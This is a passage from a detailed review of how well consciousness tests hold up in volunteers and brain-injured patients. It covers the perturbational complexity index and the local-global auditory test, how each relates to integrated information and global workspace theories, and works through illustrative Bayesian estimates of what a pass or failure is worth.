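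A measure whose definition is closer to Φ would not necessarily do better. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six such measures on networks of eight units whose activity depended on their previous activity plus random noise. The networks included rings, a fully connected network and a "small world" network, in which most connections are local and a few are long. No two measures agreed consistently across all the analyses, and only some measures reflected a combination of integration and differentiation.

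Results from people are also mixed. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues cite one study in which a measure from this family fell under anaesthesia, and another in which Φ* fell in one EEG frequency band and rose in all the others. PCI, which resembles Φ less, has separated wakefulness from anaesthesia far more cleanly. If PCI worked because it was close to Φ, measures defined more like Φ should work at least as well. Perhaps they do worse for practical reasons, since they rely on passive recordings and PCI does not. But so far, a measure's closeness to the theory has been a poor predictor of its success.

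### From small networks to brains

Nilsen and colleagues argue that any measure used to test IIT should at least agree with Φ in small networks. This requirement seems too strict for PCI. Its formula is unsuitable for short strings, so PCI could fail to agree with Φ in a network of five units but still agree with it in a cortex. Random networks are also unlike brains, and Nilsen and colleagues suggest that the measures might do better on networks that have evolved to deal with an environment.

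PCI might track changes in Φ within human brains, which share most of their structure, and still fail to rank randomly connected networks by Φ. Pulse rate, similarly, is a good measure of how hard one person is exerting themselves, but it can't be used to compare exertion across species, because a resting mouse has a much faster pulse than a running human. No simulation has established that PCI tracks Φ within human brains, and Barrett and colleagues argue that none could do so with a realistic model of the whole brain, because Φ would not be well defined for it.

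We may not need Φ to explain why PCI changes. The whole-brain model in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* offers a possible mechanism based on how activity spreads through connected areas, which one can accept without taking a view on integrated information.

### Weak and strong versions of IIT

Mediano and colleagues respond to these problems by separating strong IIT from weak IIT. Strong IIT identifies consciousness with the structure that Φ describes in every physical system. Weak IIT makes claims only about brains. It holds that integration and differentiation in brain activity help to explain consciousness, but may be neither strictly necessary nor strictly sufficient for it. On strong IIT it is enough that the brain could enter many states, whereas on weak IIT the brain must actually enter them, so researchers can look for this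 variety in recordings.

We would expect PCI to succeed in sleep and anaesthesia on either version of IIT, so its success can raise our confidence in both but does not favour strong IIT over weak IIT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives strong IIT a probability of 0.1, weak IIT without the strong claims 0.3, and neither 0.6. If the success had a probability of 0.9 on either version and 0.3 otherwise, these figures become 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33, and weak IIT is still three times as probable as strong IIT.

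It is harder to say which version supports PCI. Strong IIT has some support that doesn't involve PCI. For example, Barrett and colleagues credit it with explaining why visual experience seems spread out in space, based on the grid-like connections of certain neurons. But its link with PCI is loose, for the reasons above. Weak IIT is much more closely linked to PCI, which is designed to detect the combination of integration and differentiation that weak IIT is about. But much of the evidence for weak IIT comes from PCI's own record, so in sleep and anaesthesia the theory adds little to that record. And because this combination need not be sufficient for consciousness under weak IIT, even a doctor certain of the theory would still need to know how many unconscious patients would pass.

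Integration and differentiation can also move in opposite directions. Mediano and colleagues cite studies in which psychedelic drugs made brain signals more varied while weakening the coordination between areas. Weak IIT has no agreed rule for weighing one change against the other, so we can't use it to predict what PCI should be in such a state.

Some researchers think this division concedes too much. *Separating weak integrated information theory into inspired and aspirational approaches* (2023) distinguishes work that IIT merely inspired from "aspirational" work, which aims to test IIT and accepts trade-offs in what it measures. On this view, a proxy can help test the theory without equaling Φ. The paper also objects that weak IIT keeps the axioms of information and integration but arbitrarily drops the others. Without intrinsicality, for example, "information" could mean a message, and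 we would have to ask who reads it.

Scientists often test theories with imperfect measures, but a proxy that can support a theory must also be able to count against it. As Nilsen and colleagues point out, results from a proxy, favourable or not, bear on IIT only as far as the proxy tracks Φ. If PCI had stayed high in dreamless sleep, a defender of IIT could have said that PCI tracks Φ poorly. Anyone who would have said so should take correspondingly little encouragement from the fact that PCI fell.

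### Whether PCI also fits global neuronal workspace theory

Jean-Pierre Changeux helped to develop GNW, IIT's main rival in this field. In *About the compatibility between the perturbational complexity index and the global neuronal workspace theory*, Farisco and Changeux (2023) argue that PCI also fits GNW. On GNW, a conscious brain can sustain activity that travels through long-distance connections. A brain in which these connections work should plausibly give a complex response to a pulse, and such a response may depend on those connections.

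They also list differences between GNW and PCI. GNW gives a special role to a network that includes prefrontal and parietal cortex, and to signals that return from higher areas to lower ones. PCI does not depend on where the activity goes or which direction it travels. PCI also comes in degrees, whereas ignition is all or nothing. GNW began as a theory of how a particular content becomes conscious, while PCI concerns the person's overall state. Because a volunteer need not notice the pulse, a high PCI cannot simply be a sign that the pulse ignited the workspace. A defender of GNW must therefore also assume that a brain capable of ignition responds in a complex way even to a pulse that does not cause it.

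The fit is weakest for differentiation. In the sleeping volunteer who received a strong pulse, the response was widespread but uniform, and PCI stayed low. Someone who knew only that consciousness requires widespread, sustained activity might have expected the volunteer to be conscious. A defender of GNW can answer that ignition involves a specific pattern, in which some workspace neurons fire and the rest fall silent, so a uniform wave doesn't qualify. Farisco and Changeux acknowledge that work on GNW has usually concentrated on integration, but they find a role for diversity in the original 1998 version of the theory, in which the workspace generates and tests varied hypotheses about the world. Still, the prediction about the complexity of brain activity came from the tradition behind IIT.

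Farisco and Changeux deny that the compatibility is evidence for GNW. It may still be a reason to trust PCI, as the invented pass rates from earlier illustrate. If a theory that supports PCI is true, 80 per cent of conscious patients and 5 per cent of unconscious patients pass. Otherwise, 50 and 30 per cent do. Suppose a doctor gives IIT and GNW a credence of 0.3 each, treats them as mutually exclusive, and thinks before the test that her patient has a 0.3 probability of being conscious. If only IIT supports PCI, a pass raises that probability to 0.53. If GNW does too, a pass raises it to 0.66. Support from a second theory gives her more reason to trust PCI because the better pass rates no longer depend on IIT alone.

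This gain depends on GNW implying the better rates, not just being compatible with them. If GNW only gave us reason to expect that 60 per cent of conscious and 20 per cent of unconscious patients pass, the probability after a pass would be 0.58, not much better than with IIT alone. The link Farisco and Changeux describe is plausible but still needs checking, so the lower figure is closer to the present situation.

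The two theories lead us to expect similar results from PCI because they share an assumption, that a conscious brain needs effective communication between distant, specialised areas. Their support for PCI is therefore not independent, and if the assumption is wrong, both reasons for trusting PCI fail. The assumption is also much more modest than either theory, so someone who accepts it can trust PCI to some extent without choosing between them.

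How far to trust a PCI result can depend on which theory one believes. Suppose that an injury has destroyed most of a patient's prefrontal cortex, and that a pulse applied further back evokes a complex response in the remaining cortex. IIT gives no special reason to doubt the result, because it singles out no region in advance, but GNW does, because the workspace's long-distance connections are especially dense in the missing tissue. The patient's doctor has to decide how much to believe each theory, or find out how well PCI has worked in patients with similar damage.

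## Experiments with people whose state is known

Researchers can change a healthy adult's consciousness and check whether a test's result changes too. They can distract her so that she misses a sound, let her fall asleep, or give her an anaesthetic and then wake her. If the test tracks consciousness, its result should change when her consciousness does and stay the same when only something else changes, such as whether she can move or has to answer questions. Researchers compare each person with herself, so differences between brains matter less than when they compare patients with volunteers.

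The design depends on people's reports. An awake volunteer can say at once whether she heard something, but a sleeping one can't, so researchers wake her and ask what she was experiencing just before. Her answer may be wrong. Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, used a cuff to keep the muscle relaxant out of one forearm during general anaesthesia, so that patients could still squeeze a hand. Twelve of 260 patients squeezed on request, and no patient later remembered anything from the operation. So someone who reports no experience may have had one and forgotten it. Someone who reports a dream may have started dreaming only as she woke.

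### Distraction

In the 2009 study by Bekinschtein and colleagues, the global effect disappeared when volunteers did a demanding visual task. Based on GNW, Marti, Thibault and Dehaene expected the same result in *How Does the Extraction of Local and Global Auditory Regularities Vary* (2014). They played the five-tone sequences to 22 adults and recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces (magnetoencephalography, or MEG). On most trials, five coloured rings appeared with the tones, and participants judged whether more were blue or yellow. They were right on 76 to 80 per cent of trials, so the task was hard. The rare sequences still evoked a larger late response than the frequent ones.

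Participants showed no significant global effect on trials with tones alone, when they were free to listen. The researchers had made the two sequences equally common on these trials, so neither was surprising. Among participants who had first learned the pattern by listening without distraction, responses to the two sequences differed at the start and gradually became alike. So a person can be awake and attentive and still show no global effect if she has no reason to expect one sequence rather than the other.

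Marti and colleagues think the distraction failed because the rings and tones came at nearly the same time. Participants could have combined them into a single audiovisual event and noticed when it changed. In the 2009 study, the pictures and sounds came at unrelated times. The brain's response to the rings was also larger when the tones broke the pattern, which supports this explanation.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, and they support it with brain activity rather than what participants said they had noticed. The rare sequences did not make participants slower or less accurate at judging the rings. If participants noticed the rare sequences, the global effect correctly indicated what they were conscious of. If they didn't, the effect can occur without conscious access to the pattern, and an important part of the case for the test is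 wrong.

### Sleep and anaesthesia

Distracted volunteers are still conscious, so these experiments cannot show how often unconscious people pass. Strauss and colleagues therefore tested volunteers who had slept little the night before and took a morning nap during the recording. The volunteers heard sequences of five vowels and had to press a button whenever they noticed a rare sequence, even while drifting off. In N1, the lightest stage of sleep, they responded only some of the time. The global effect was present while they responded and vanished as soon as they stopped. It was also absent in N2, a deeper stage of non-REM sleep, and in REM sleep. Even a computer program trained on the N2 recordings could not distinguish the brain's responses to rare and frequent sequences.

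The first response to the vowels in the sleepers' auditory cortex was as large as during wakefulness, although in N2 it came about 100 milliseconds after a sound, compared with 73 milliseconds in people who were awake. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the brain, also cites evidence that auditory cortex keeps most of its response to sounds in the deeper stages of sleep. So the global effect did not disappear merely because the sounds failed to reach the cortex.

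The one exception was in N2, where sequences that the volunteers had already heard while awake produced a small, brief global effect, mostly within the first 200 milliseconds. New sequences produced none. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the brain had stored the familiar sequences as units, much like words, and reacted automatically when one of them changed. This seems right, because the effect was early and did not spread widely. But a program trained on waking recordings could pick out the rare familiar sequences between 196 and 252 milliseconds. Perez and colleagues' criterion for patients accepts differences lasting 20 milliseconds from 200 milliseconds onwards, so a sleeping person might occasionally pass.

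People woken from REM sleep usually report dreams, so many of the volunteers who showed no global effect during REM sleep were probably conscious. Strauss and colleagues describe sleep as unconsciousness of the environment, and the effect does seem to depend on whether someone is aware of the sounds. GNW can explain why a dreamer would show no effect, since a dream could occupy the workspace and leave no room for the vowels. But if the test is meant to detect whether someone is conscious at all, a dreamer who fails it should count as a false negative.

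Patients with epilepsy sometimes have electrodes inside their brains for a week or two so that doctors can find the source of their seizures. They sleep in hospital during this time and have a general anaesthetic when surgeons remove the electrodes, so researchers can record from the same person awake, asleep and anaesthetised. *Auditory Predictive Coding across Awareness States under Anesthesia* (Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues, 2018) reports recordings from such patients under the anaesthetic propofol. Doses too low to make the patients unresponsive suppressed the global effect. The local effect persisted in auditory cortex even after patients stopped responding.

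*Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep* (Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 patients to find out whether this was specific to propofol. Seven received dexmedetomidine, a sedative that acts on different receptors and produces a state much like non-REM sleep. Five, including one of those seven, took daytime naps. The table shows how many of the 863 recording sites in the seven sedated patients had a significant effect in the averaged response.

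| State | Sites with a local effect | Sites with a global effect |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 285 | 202 |
| Sedated but responsive | 157 | 64 |
| Unresponsive | 87 | 0 |

This replicates the propofol result with a different drug, and it is the most direct evidence so far that it is hard to pass the test without being conscious. But seven people is a small sample. Even if 35 per cent of unconscious people could show a global effect, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of the seven would show it. The researchers also inferred unconsciousness from unresponsiveness, and they acknowledge that some patients may have been dreaming.

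The global effect depended closely on whether patients were doing the task, which was to press a button when they heard a rare sequence. Under light sedation, only the four patients who still did the task showed the effect. Five patients took naps. When tested awake, the three who detected between 47 and 78 per cent of the rare sequences showed the effect, and the two who detected 12.5 and 6 per cent did not. During sleep, the effect appeared at only two sites, both in a patient who pressed the button a few times and had probably woken briefly.

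Nourski and colleagues conclude that the global effect is a sign of attention and effort rather than of consciousness itself, and that its absence cannot show that an unresponsive patient is unconscious. They suggest checking instead whether the local effect is confined to auditory cortex, a pattern they found in unresponsive people with each of the two drugs and during sleep. Strauss and colleagues point out that the global effect is almost identical when people only listen attentively, so it does not depend on pressing the button. But listeners apparently have to follow the sequences, which many conscious patients may be unable to do.

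*Sedation Modulates Frontotemporal Predictive Coding Circuits and the Double Surprise Acceleration Effect* suggests how sedation might interfere. The study used EEG to estimate where the brain's responses to the sequences came from. It distinguishes early activity in auditory areas, a middle phase in which frontal and temporal areas influence one another, and later activity across much of the brain. Propofol sedation weakened the interactions in the middle phase. On this account, sedation makes it harder for the sounds to reach the workspace, which fits GNW. So someone whose workspace still works could show a weak global effect because of a problem at an earlier stage.

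### How often healthy people pass

Rutiku and colleagues measured how often the test works under good conditions. They gave 15 healthy people the local-global procedure and two simpler procedures, one designed to evoke the automatic MMN and the other the P3b. All 15 showed a local effect, although it was only marginally significant in one. Fourteen showed a P3b in the simpler procedure designed to evoke it, but only 13 showed a global effect in the local-global procedure.

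One of the two people without a global effect counted the rare sequences badly and lacked a P3b in the simpler task, so this person may not have been paying attention. The other counted well in both tasks. Rutiku and colleagues had expected every attentive participant to pass, and they suggest that the local-global procedure, which took about 33 minutes, may be too complicated. The simpler P3b task took less than 12 minutes.

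Thirteen out of 15 is 87 per cent, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 98 per cent. Faugeras and colleagues had found the effect in all eight of their healthy volunteers. These figures suggest that the test is fairly sensitive when people are young, can hear, understand the instructions and try to count. They provide little evidence about its sensitivity in conscious people who don't meet those conditions.

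The study did provide good evidence for one step in the derivation of the test, that the late global effect in healthy people is a P3b. People with a large P3b in the simple task also tended to have a large global effect (the correlation was 0.78 between 300 and 500 milliseconds), and the two responses did not differ systematically in timing or position on the scalp. Whether a P3b is a sign of conscious access is more controversial.

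### The dispute over the P3b

Counting the rare sequences could itself produce part of the late response. Most experiments on conscious perception have a similar problem, because someone who notices a stimulus usually also has to prepare a report, and the P3b could come from that preparation. Tivadar, Knight and Tzovara (2021), in *Automatic Sensory Predictions*, describe a long-standing proposal that the broader P300 reflects the updating of expectations and working memory, a process that depends on attention. If so, the wave would often accompany conscious experience without being a sign of experience itself.

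In *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect post-perceptual processes, not visual awareness*, Pitts, Padwal and colleagues (2014) varied whether people were aware of a visual stimulus and, independently, whether it mattered for their task. The stimulus evoked a large P3 when it was relevant to the task, but no P3 when it was irrelevant, even in people who were aware of it.

Cohen, Ortego and colleagues (2020), in *Distinguishing the Neural Correlates of Perceptual Awareness and Postperceptual Processing*, showed participants pictures of animals and objects. Other images appeared either close enough in time to the pictures to hide them or far enough away to leave them visible. Participants reported what they saw in one condition and only looked in another. Visible pictures evoked a strong P3b when participants had to report them and none when they didn't. It is hard to believe that participants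 stopped experiencing the pictures when they didn't have to report them, so these results are strong evidence that conscious perception can occur without a P3b.

Silverstein, Snodgrass and colleagues (2015) claimed the reverse in *P3b, consciousness, and complex unconscious processing*. They showed participants rare and frequent stimuli that, by a strict standard, the participants could not detect, and the rare ones still evoked a P3b. Naccache, Marti and colleagues (2016), who include defenders of GNW, replied in *Why the P3b is still a plausible correlate of conscious access?* In such experiments it is hard to rule out that participants glimpse the stimulus on a few trials, and an averaged response can't show whether every trial produced a small wave or a few trials produced a large one. Silverstein and colleagues may still be right, but their result is less secure than the finding that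 people can see things without a P3b.

Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) give a more constructive defence of GNW in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing independent of report*. They measured how much the brain's response varied from trial to trial, rather than looking for a particular wave. They played faint sounds in noise, including some that people heard on some trials and missed on others. If hearing a sound involves ignition, the brain's late response to it should be either strong or almost absent, with few trials in between.

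They found this split from about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the sound, even when participants had no task. The late activity also predicted what participants said when researchers interrupted them at random moments to ask what they had been experiencing. It came from much the same network as when people had to report every sound, except for some frontal areas involved in carrying out tasks. This is the kind of evidence the theory needed, but the experiment removed only the act of reporting, because participants could still report the sounds.

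Sergent and colleagues' result supports GNW more than it supports the global effect test. The test relies on the assumption that ignition appears on the scalp as a P3b. If people can consciously see a picture without a P3b, then either ignition can occur without the wave or experience can occur without ignition. A defender of GNW will naturally choose the first option, but must then accept that the test can miss ignition even in a healthy, attentive person. A test for the split between strong and absent responses would be more closely linked to the theory, but it would have to work for individual patients.

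The result of Silverstein and colleagues suggests that a P3b can occur without conscious access, but their participants were awake and conscious of other things, so a doctor who took the wave as a sign that they were conscious would have been right. A false pass requires a P3b in someone who isn't conscious of anything, and the experiments on sleep and anaesthesia test this more directly. So far they suggest that a pass deserves some trust, but this trust depends more on a small number of observations than on the theory.

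### PCI and anaesthetic dreams

PCI does not depend on attention to a sound, so it could in principle detect consciousness in people who are cut off from their surroundings. Casali and colleagues called for a test of this in 2013, and Sarasso, Boly and colleagues carried one out in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (2015). They gave 18 healthy volunteers enough propofol, xenon or ketamine to make them unresponsive, with six volunteers per drug. After the volunteers woke, they were asked what they had experienced.

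People given propofol or xenon reported no experience, while those given ketamine reported long, vivid dreams unrelated to their surroundings. A magnetic pulse evoked a weak, local response under propofol and a large, widespread but uniform response under xenon. PCI was low in both cases. The response under ketamine was widespread and varied, much as in wakefulness, and PCI was high.

All the volunteers were equally unresponsive, so PCI was not simply measuring whether someone could respond. Ketamine's effect on NMDA receptors, which help neurons excite one another, can't explain the high PCI under ketamine either, because xenon also blocks these receptors and PCI was low under xenon. The xenon result, like the response to strong pulses in sleep, supports measuring differentiation as well as spread.

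The timing of the dreams is the weakest point. If some of them occurred only as the ketamine wore off, PCI may have been high while the volunteers were unconscious. If some volunteers given propofol dreamed and forgot, PCI is less sensitive than it looks. The samples were also small. Even if only 60 per cent of dreaming, unresponsive people had a high PCI, a group of six such people would all have one about 1 time in 20.

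### PCI in dreaming sleep

Studying sleep can reduce both problems, because researchers can wake people within moments of the last pulse. *Cortical reactivity and effective connectivity during REM sleep in humans* (Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues, 2010) found that pulses in REM sleep evoked widespread and varied activity similar to that in wakefulness, whereas responses in non-REM sleep earlier the same night had been local and uniform. In a larger set of PCI recordings reported by Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), people who reported dreams on waking from REM sleep had higher values than every unconscious volunteer.

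But REM sleep differs from non-REM sleep in many ways besides dreaming. Nieminen, Gosseries and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness* by studying only non-REM sleep, in which people sometimes dream and sometimes don't. They applied pulses, woke the sleepers and asked whether they had been experiencing anything. The pulses had evoked a larger negative wave and a shorter response when sleepers then reported no experience than when they reported a dream. Longer dream reports went with smaller waves.

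The researchers interpret the large negative wave as a sign that neurons fall silent shortly after a pulse, which would interrupt the exchange of signals between areas. This interpretation explains why PCI falls in dreamless sleep, and it does not rely on the whole of IIT. The finding is harder to dismiss than a comparison of different drugs or stages of sleep, because so much else stayed the same. But the differences were in the size and duration of the response, and the study does not show that PCI could be used to determine reliably whether a single sleeper was dreaming.

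A dreamer in REM sleep is therefore likely to fail the global effect test but have a high PCI. We would expect the same results from an unresponsive patient who is conscious but isn't following the sounds, so a doctor who sees them shouldn't treat them as a contradiction.

### Richness or presence

Casali and colleagues took intermediate values of PCI to indicate intermediate levels of consciousness. If PCI measures how much consciousness someone has, or how rich her experience is, it might rise when drugs make experience unusually vivid. Farnes, Juel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses* by giving ten volunteers a low dose of ketamine, which altered their experiences but left them awake. Their brain activity without stimulation became more varied, and the increase was related to how altered they said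 their experience was, but their PCI did not change significantly.

In *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, Ort, Smallridge and colleagues (2023) report a similar pattern with psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms. Psilocybin made spontaneous activity more varied but did not make the responses to magnetic pulses more complex. The two drugs act on different receptors, which makes the matching results somewhat stronger evidence, but studies this small could easily miss a modest change in PCI.

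Farnes and colleagues suggest that PCI reflects the brain's capacity to sustain consciousness and that the variety of spontaneous activity reflects what the person is experiencing. This fits the evidence well, but so do other explanations. PCI could follow the level of consciousness up to ordinary wakefulness and then stop rising, even if consciousness increased further. Or psychedelic experience might be strange without being richer, in which case no measure of richness should rise. Researchers would need an independent measure of richness to decide between these explanations, and questionnaires about unusual experiences don't obviously provide one.

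These results hardly matter to a doctor who only wants to know whether her patient is conscious. For that purpose, it is an advantage if PCI changes little between an ordinary experience and a hallucination. But the results are a reason not to infer from a higher PCI that one conscious patient has a richer experience than another. They also give little support to the idea that PCI works by measuring what IIT calls the quantity of consciousness, although IIT doesn't clearly imply that psychedelics should increase that quantity.

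### From healthy brains to damaged ones

Sleep and anaesthesia change activity throughout an intact cortex, and the changes reverse within minutes or hours. A severe injury can destroy one area, disconnect another and leave a third almost normal. The pass rates of volunteers therefore may not apply to patients, even if every volunteer's report was accurate.

Conscious patients are likely to fail the global effect test more often than volunteers, because an injury can take away the hearing, memory or concentration it requires. The rate of false passes could also differ, because an unconscious patient might keep a working circuit that reacts to a change in a familiar pattern. Finding that the circuit stops reacting in sleep doesn't rule this out, because the whole brain is in a different state during sleep.

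PCI depends instead on the condition of the tissue under the coil. In *Local sleep-like cortical reactivity in the awake brain after focal injury* (2020), Sarasso, D'Ambrosio and colleagues applied pulses to conscious people with damage to part of the brain. Near the damage, the cortex responded with the kind of simple slow wave that healthy people produce in dreamless sleep. In a healthy volunteer, such a response is good evidence of unconsciousness, but these patients were awake and could say that they were.

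## What the tests show in patients with brain injury

To evaluate a test in patients who cannot report, researchers compare its results with either the bedside diagnosis on the day of the test or the patient's condition months later. Neither comparison shows whether the patient was conscious during the test. The two standards also differ in which patients they count as conscious. Comparisons with the bedside diagnosis usually count patients in MCS as conscious, but Perez and colleagues, who interviewed relatives by telephone after six months, counted patients as recovered only if they could clearly communicate. A patient who had improved from UWS to MCS therefore counted as not recovered.

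A test can also predict recovery without detecting consciousness. Tivadar and colleagues list a study in which 88 of 346 patients in coma had a brain response to tones of unusual length. The response was more common among those who later woke up, but we don't conclude from this that they were conscious while in coma. The response probably shows only that part of their auditory cortex still worked, which is a good sign for the rest of the brain.

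### How often patients show the global effect

Faugeras and colleagues made 100 recordings of patients who could not communicate. They discarded 33 because the signal was poor and two because the patient was sedated, which left 65 recordings from 49 patients. A neurologist examined each patient with the CRS-R earlier on the day of the recording.

Two patients with UWS showed the global effect, and both began to show behavioural signs of consciousness within three or four days. Of the 20 patients with UWS who did not show the effect, only two began to show such signs within a week. If the effect were unrelated to early recovery, there would be about a 1 in 40 chance that both patients who showed it would be among the four who recovered.

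If the bedside diagnoses are right, the test had a specificity of 92 per cent and a sensitivity of 27 per cent. Faugeras and colleagues suggest that the two patients who showed the effect despite being diagnosed as unconscious were already conscious when tested, which would raise the specificity to 100 per cent. This interpretation is reasonable, but the 100 per cent figure depends entirely on it. By the same reasoning, the two patients who recovered within a week without showing the effect may also have been conscious when tested, which would mean the test missed them.

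The same team later extended the series to 158 recordings from 104 patients. Injuries can change the timing and position of a brain response, so King, Faugeras and colleagues (2013), in *Single-trial decoding of auditory novelty responses facilitates the detection of residual consciousness*, trained a computer program on each patient's recording. A patient passed if the program could tell rare sequences from frequent ones better than chance. The table shows how many recordings had a global effect in the 2012 and 2013 studies, and how many patients had one in the 2021 study by Perez and colleagues, who returned to the older method of comparing averages.

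| Year of study | UWS | MCS | Conscious (emerged from MCS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2 of 24 (8%) | 4 of 28 (14%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| 2013 | 14% of 70 | 31% of 65 | 52% of 23 |
| 2021 | 32 of 138 (23%) | 33 of 142 (23%) | 15 of 29 (52%) |

The three studies are not independent. The 2013 series includes the 65 recordings from 2012, and the 2021 study drew its patients from the same hospital over a period that overlaps with those of both earlier studies.

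Only the figure for conscious patients is stable, at a little over half. In the 2013 study, 27 of 28 people without a disorder of consciousness passed when they attended to the sounds, so the pass rate in volunteers plainly does not carry over to patients. Perez and colleagues point out that a patient has to do several things besides being conscious. She has to hear the sounds, attend to them, grasp the pattern, keep it in mind and notice the exceptions. If each of these five steps succeeded in 88 per cent of conscious patients, independently of the others, only 53 per cent would pass. (The 88 per cent is invented, but it shows how modest impairments add up.)

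The pass rate among patients with UWS nearly tripled between the 2012 study and the 2021 study by Perez and colleagues. Looser criteria may explain part of the rise. The 2012 study required differences significant at the 1 per cent level, whereas the 2021 study accepted 5 per cent. When a patient had several recordings, Perez and colleagues also kept the first one that showed the effect, which gave some patients extra chances to pass.

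### What a pass is worth

Suppose we use the 2013 figures and treat every patient with UWS as unconscious. If we take the patients who had emerged from MCS as our sample of conscious patients, a pass multiplies the odds that a patient is conscious by 52/14, or about 3.7, and a failure multiplies them by 48/86, or about 0.56. If we use the patients in MCS instead, both results change the odds less. The last two columns are calculated for a patient who had a 0.3 probability of being conscious before the test.

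| Sample of conscious patients | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerged from MCS | 3.7 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| MCS | 2.2 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

It isn't obvious which row a doctor should use, because she wants to know about people who are conscious but appear to have UWS, and neither group consists of such people. Some of these patients might do better than either group because their minds are clear and only their bodies are paralysed, while others might be barely conscious and do worse.

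King and colleagues call the test "asymmetrical", meaning that a pass strongly indicates consciousness but a failure does not rule it out. They are right about failures, but their claim about passes doesn't follow from the table, in which a pass leaves the doctor close to undecided. That claim holds only if many of the patients with UWS who passed were conscious.

With the 2021 figures, a pass would be even less informative, because it was exactly as common in UWS as in MCS and so does not help show which group a patient belongs to. Perez and colleagues respond by questioning the diagnosis. A patient needs a working network in the cortex to follow an object with her eyes, but they argue that such networks can operate unconsciously. If so, a diagnosis of MCS would show that parts of the cortex are working, but not whether the patient is conscious. They may be right, but anyone who accepts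 their argument can no longer use MCS patients as a sample of conscious patients when the results are favourable.

### Errors or missed consciousness

Let h be the share of the UWS recordings that came from patients who were in fact conscious, and f the rate at which unconscious patients pass. If the hidden conscious patients pass as often as those who had emerged from MCS, then:

0.14 = (h × 0.52) + ((1 − h) × f)

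This is one equation with two unknowns, and very different answers fit it equally well.

| UWS recordings from conscious patients | Unconscious patients who pass | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 9.8% | 5.3 |
| 20% | 4.5% | 12 |
| 27% | 0% | no limit |

So the same data are compatible with both a fairly weak test and one that no unconscious patient ever passes. Testing more patients would make the 14 per cent figure more precise, but we would still not know which row is correct.

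King and colleagues diagnosed their patients from a single CRS-R session, which often misses signs that repeated sessions reveal, so some of the 70 UWS diagnoses were probably wrong. But Perez and colleagues used the best of two to five examinations and found a higher pass rate in UWS. Only about half of the UWS passes in King and colleagues' 2013 study remained significant after correction for the number of patients tested. If the researchers used the customary 5 per cent threshold before this correction, noise alone would produce three or four passes in 70 recordings.

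Perez and colleagues also mention that various brain measures suggest hidden consciousness in around 15 per cent of patients whom experts diagnose with UWS. Using that figure in the equation would give a false pass rate of about 7 per cent. But one of the studies they cite for the figure is the 2013 study, so the calculation would use the passes in UWS as evidence that those passes are correct.

Someone who is confident in GNW, and in the assumptions that link it to the test, has a reason to favour the lower rows of the table. If the theory and those assumptions are right, an unconscious brain should rarely produce a late global effect, so most of the passes must come from conscious patients. This argument gives someone who doubts GNW no reason to favour those rows, so researchers rely heavily on the theory when they describe these patients as cases of missed consciousness.

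### Recovery after a global effect

Perez and colleagues also compared the effect with simpler ways of predicting which survivors would recover. The table shows how much each result multiplies the odds of recovery.

| Predictor | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Global effect | 2.2 | 0.77 |
| Local effect | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| Bedside diagnosis (MCS or better) | 2.1 | 0.19 |

The presence of a global effect was no more informative than a favourable bedside diagnosis, within the precision of the study. Its absence was much less informative than an unfavourable bedside diagnosis. Perez and colleagues suggest that the test could be most valuable where no one trained to examine patients well is available.

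Results like these can be misleading if doctors withdraw life support more often from patients who fail the test, since failing it would then cause the bad outcome it predicted. This probably didn't happen here, because 39 per cent of patients died whether or not they showed the effect.

Perez and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant result among patients who had not yet emerged from MCS to the small sample. They calculate that the same proportions in three times as many patients would have been significant. This is true, but a larger study would have to test whether the proportions stayed the same. They lean towards the view that the effect detects existing consciousness, because in earlier work it was closely tied to people's ability to report the irregular sequences. If so, the effect may predict that a patient who is already conscious will later show it in her behaviour.

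### The dispute about coma

A pass by someone who is clearly unconscious would count much more strongly against the test than a pass by a patient with UWS. Tzovara, Simonin and colleagues (2015), in *Neural detection of complex sound sequences in the absence of consciousness*, reported such passes among 24 people in coma after cardiac arrest. They used a computer program to compare the brain's responses to rare and frequent sequences. The program could tell the responses apart in ten patients, five of whom were sedated, cooled and impossible to rouse at the time.

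Naccache, King and colleagues (2015) replied in *Neural detection of complex sound sequences or of statistical regularities* that these patients' brains might have detected something simpler than the pattern of whole sequences. The result might reflect, for example, the part of the automatic response to changed tones that remains after rare sequences are compared with frequent ones. In *Reply*, Tzovara and colleagues still described their finding as unconscious processing of global regularities.

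The test's defenders say that a pass suggests hidden consciousness in patients with UWS but a flaw in the analysis in patients in coma. This difference is partly justified, even though it seems inconsistent, and the justification doesn't depend on GNW. Suppose a sedated patient in coma has a 1 per cent chance of being conscious. If a pass multiplies the odds by 3.7, that chance rises to less than 4 per cent. A doctor should still believe that the patient is unconscious and look for another explanation of the pass.

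The explanation could still be that the global effect doesn't require consciousness. To rule this out, defenders of the test need evidence for their alternative, and the 2013 study by King and colleagues provides some. The researchers played the tones to healthy volunteers who were busy with a visual task. A program trained and tested on sequences with the same ending could still tell rare sequences from frequent ones slightly better than chance. When the researchers trained it on sequences with one ending and tested it on sequences with the other, it did no better than chance. So people who aren't attending to the tones can pass the test because the program uses information that has little to do with the global rule, and training and testing on different endings prevents this.

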